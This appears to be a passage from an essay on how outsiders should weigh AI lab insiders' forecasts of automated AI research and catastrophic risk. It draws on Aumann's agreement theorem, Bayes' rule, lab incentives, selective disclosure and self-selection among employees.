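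Part of the revision reflects things outsiders could have known, since Anthropic had already published estimates of a substantial speed-up. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz worried that some people were now overreacting. He had seen the same report and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### When an insider's opinion is evidence

Outsiders may not need to see private evidence if they can learn what an insider concluded from it. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior for an event and their posteriors are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. A person's prior is the probability they would give the event before either person had any private information, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the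 other knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose the outsider at 10% meets an insider who has all the same evidence and more, and who estimates 50%. If the outsider is sure that the insider started from the same prior and is reasoning correctly, they should move to 50% without asking what the insider saw, because the estimate already reflects that evidence. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". When each person has evidence that the other lacks, they may have to exchange estimates several times before they agree.

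If two Bayesians still disagree after an honest exchange of opinions, private information alone can't explain the disagreement. They must have had different priors, or at least one of them doubts that the other is reasoning well or speaking honestly. Outsiders can reasonably have both doubts about lab employees.

Bayes' rule shows how much the doubts matter:

*new odds* = *old odds* × (chance of hearing the statement if the danger is real / chance of hearing it if not)

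An outsider who thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real puts the odds at 1 to 9. To reach 50%, the outsider would have to think the insider nine times as likely to sound this alarmed if the danger were real as if it were not. If the insider were only three times as likely, the odds would become 3 to 9, or 25%. If the insider would say the same thing in either case, the outsider's estimate should stay at 10%.

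In early 2026, some lab researchers whom the AI Futures Project's forecasters respected kept saying, in public and in private, that AI would soon automate AI research. They expected this sooner than the forecasters did. The forecasters gave their view a little weight, but noted that many other researchers expected it to take longer. They reasoned that if nobody at the labs had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so it had to count slightly in its favour that some did.

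Incentives can push a lab's statements in either direction. Claims of rapid progress attract investors and recruits, and claims that the risk is under control may keep regulators away. A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests. According to Mother Jones, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in November 2026 that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people. He was speaking for himself, and such a warning doesn't obviously help OpenAI. But he had worked on these risks for years before he joined the board, so he may have started from a much higher estimate than most outsiders. Mother Jones also notes that the people who fear these risks most belong to a small community. If they have persuaded one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached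 the same view independently.

A lab that chooses which results to publish can lead readers to the wrong estimate even when everything it says is true, and readers can correct for this only if they know how the lab chooses. Readers of Anthropic's public risk report in August, for example, couldn't tell how close the company's estimate of the speed-up was to a factor of two. Similarly, an employee who can discuss only what the company has approved may give an overall estimate that reflects everything they know, but they can't defend it with the evidence that matters most, so a listener can't tell whether it is well founded or careless.

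A trusted go-between can help, as METR did when it reported its own conclusions from evidence that Anthropic had redacted. Outsiders then also have to consider METR's incentives. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered a job to one of the study's co-authors during the project. The researcher turned it down, and METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work. No METR employee owned shares in Anthropic at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

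People who think AI will soon transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at a frontier lab, so an employee who puts the chance at 50% may have held a similar estimate before joining. A survey could separate the effect of this self-selection from the effect of access to private knowledge by asking employees for their estimates when they join and again a year later, and asking similar people outside the labs at the same times. If the employees' estimates changed by 15 points more on average than the outsiders', access would be a plausible reason. If both groups' estimates changed by the same amount, public news could explain the change, and the original difference between the groups would have come from who chose to work at the labs.
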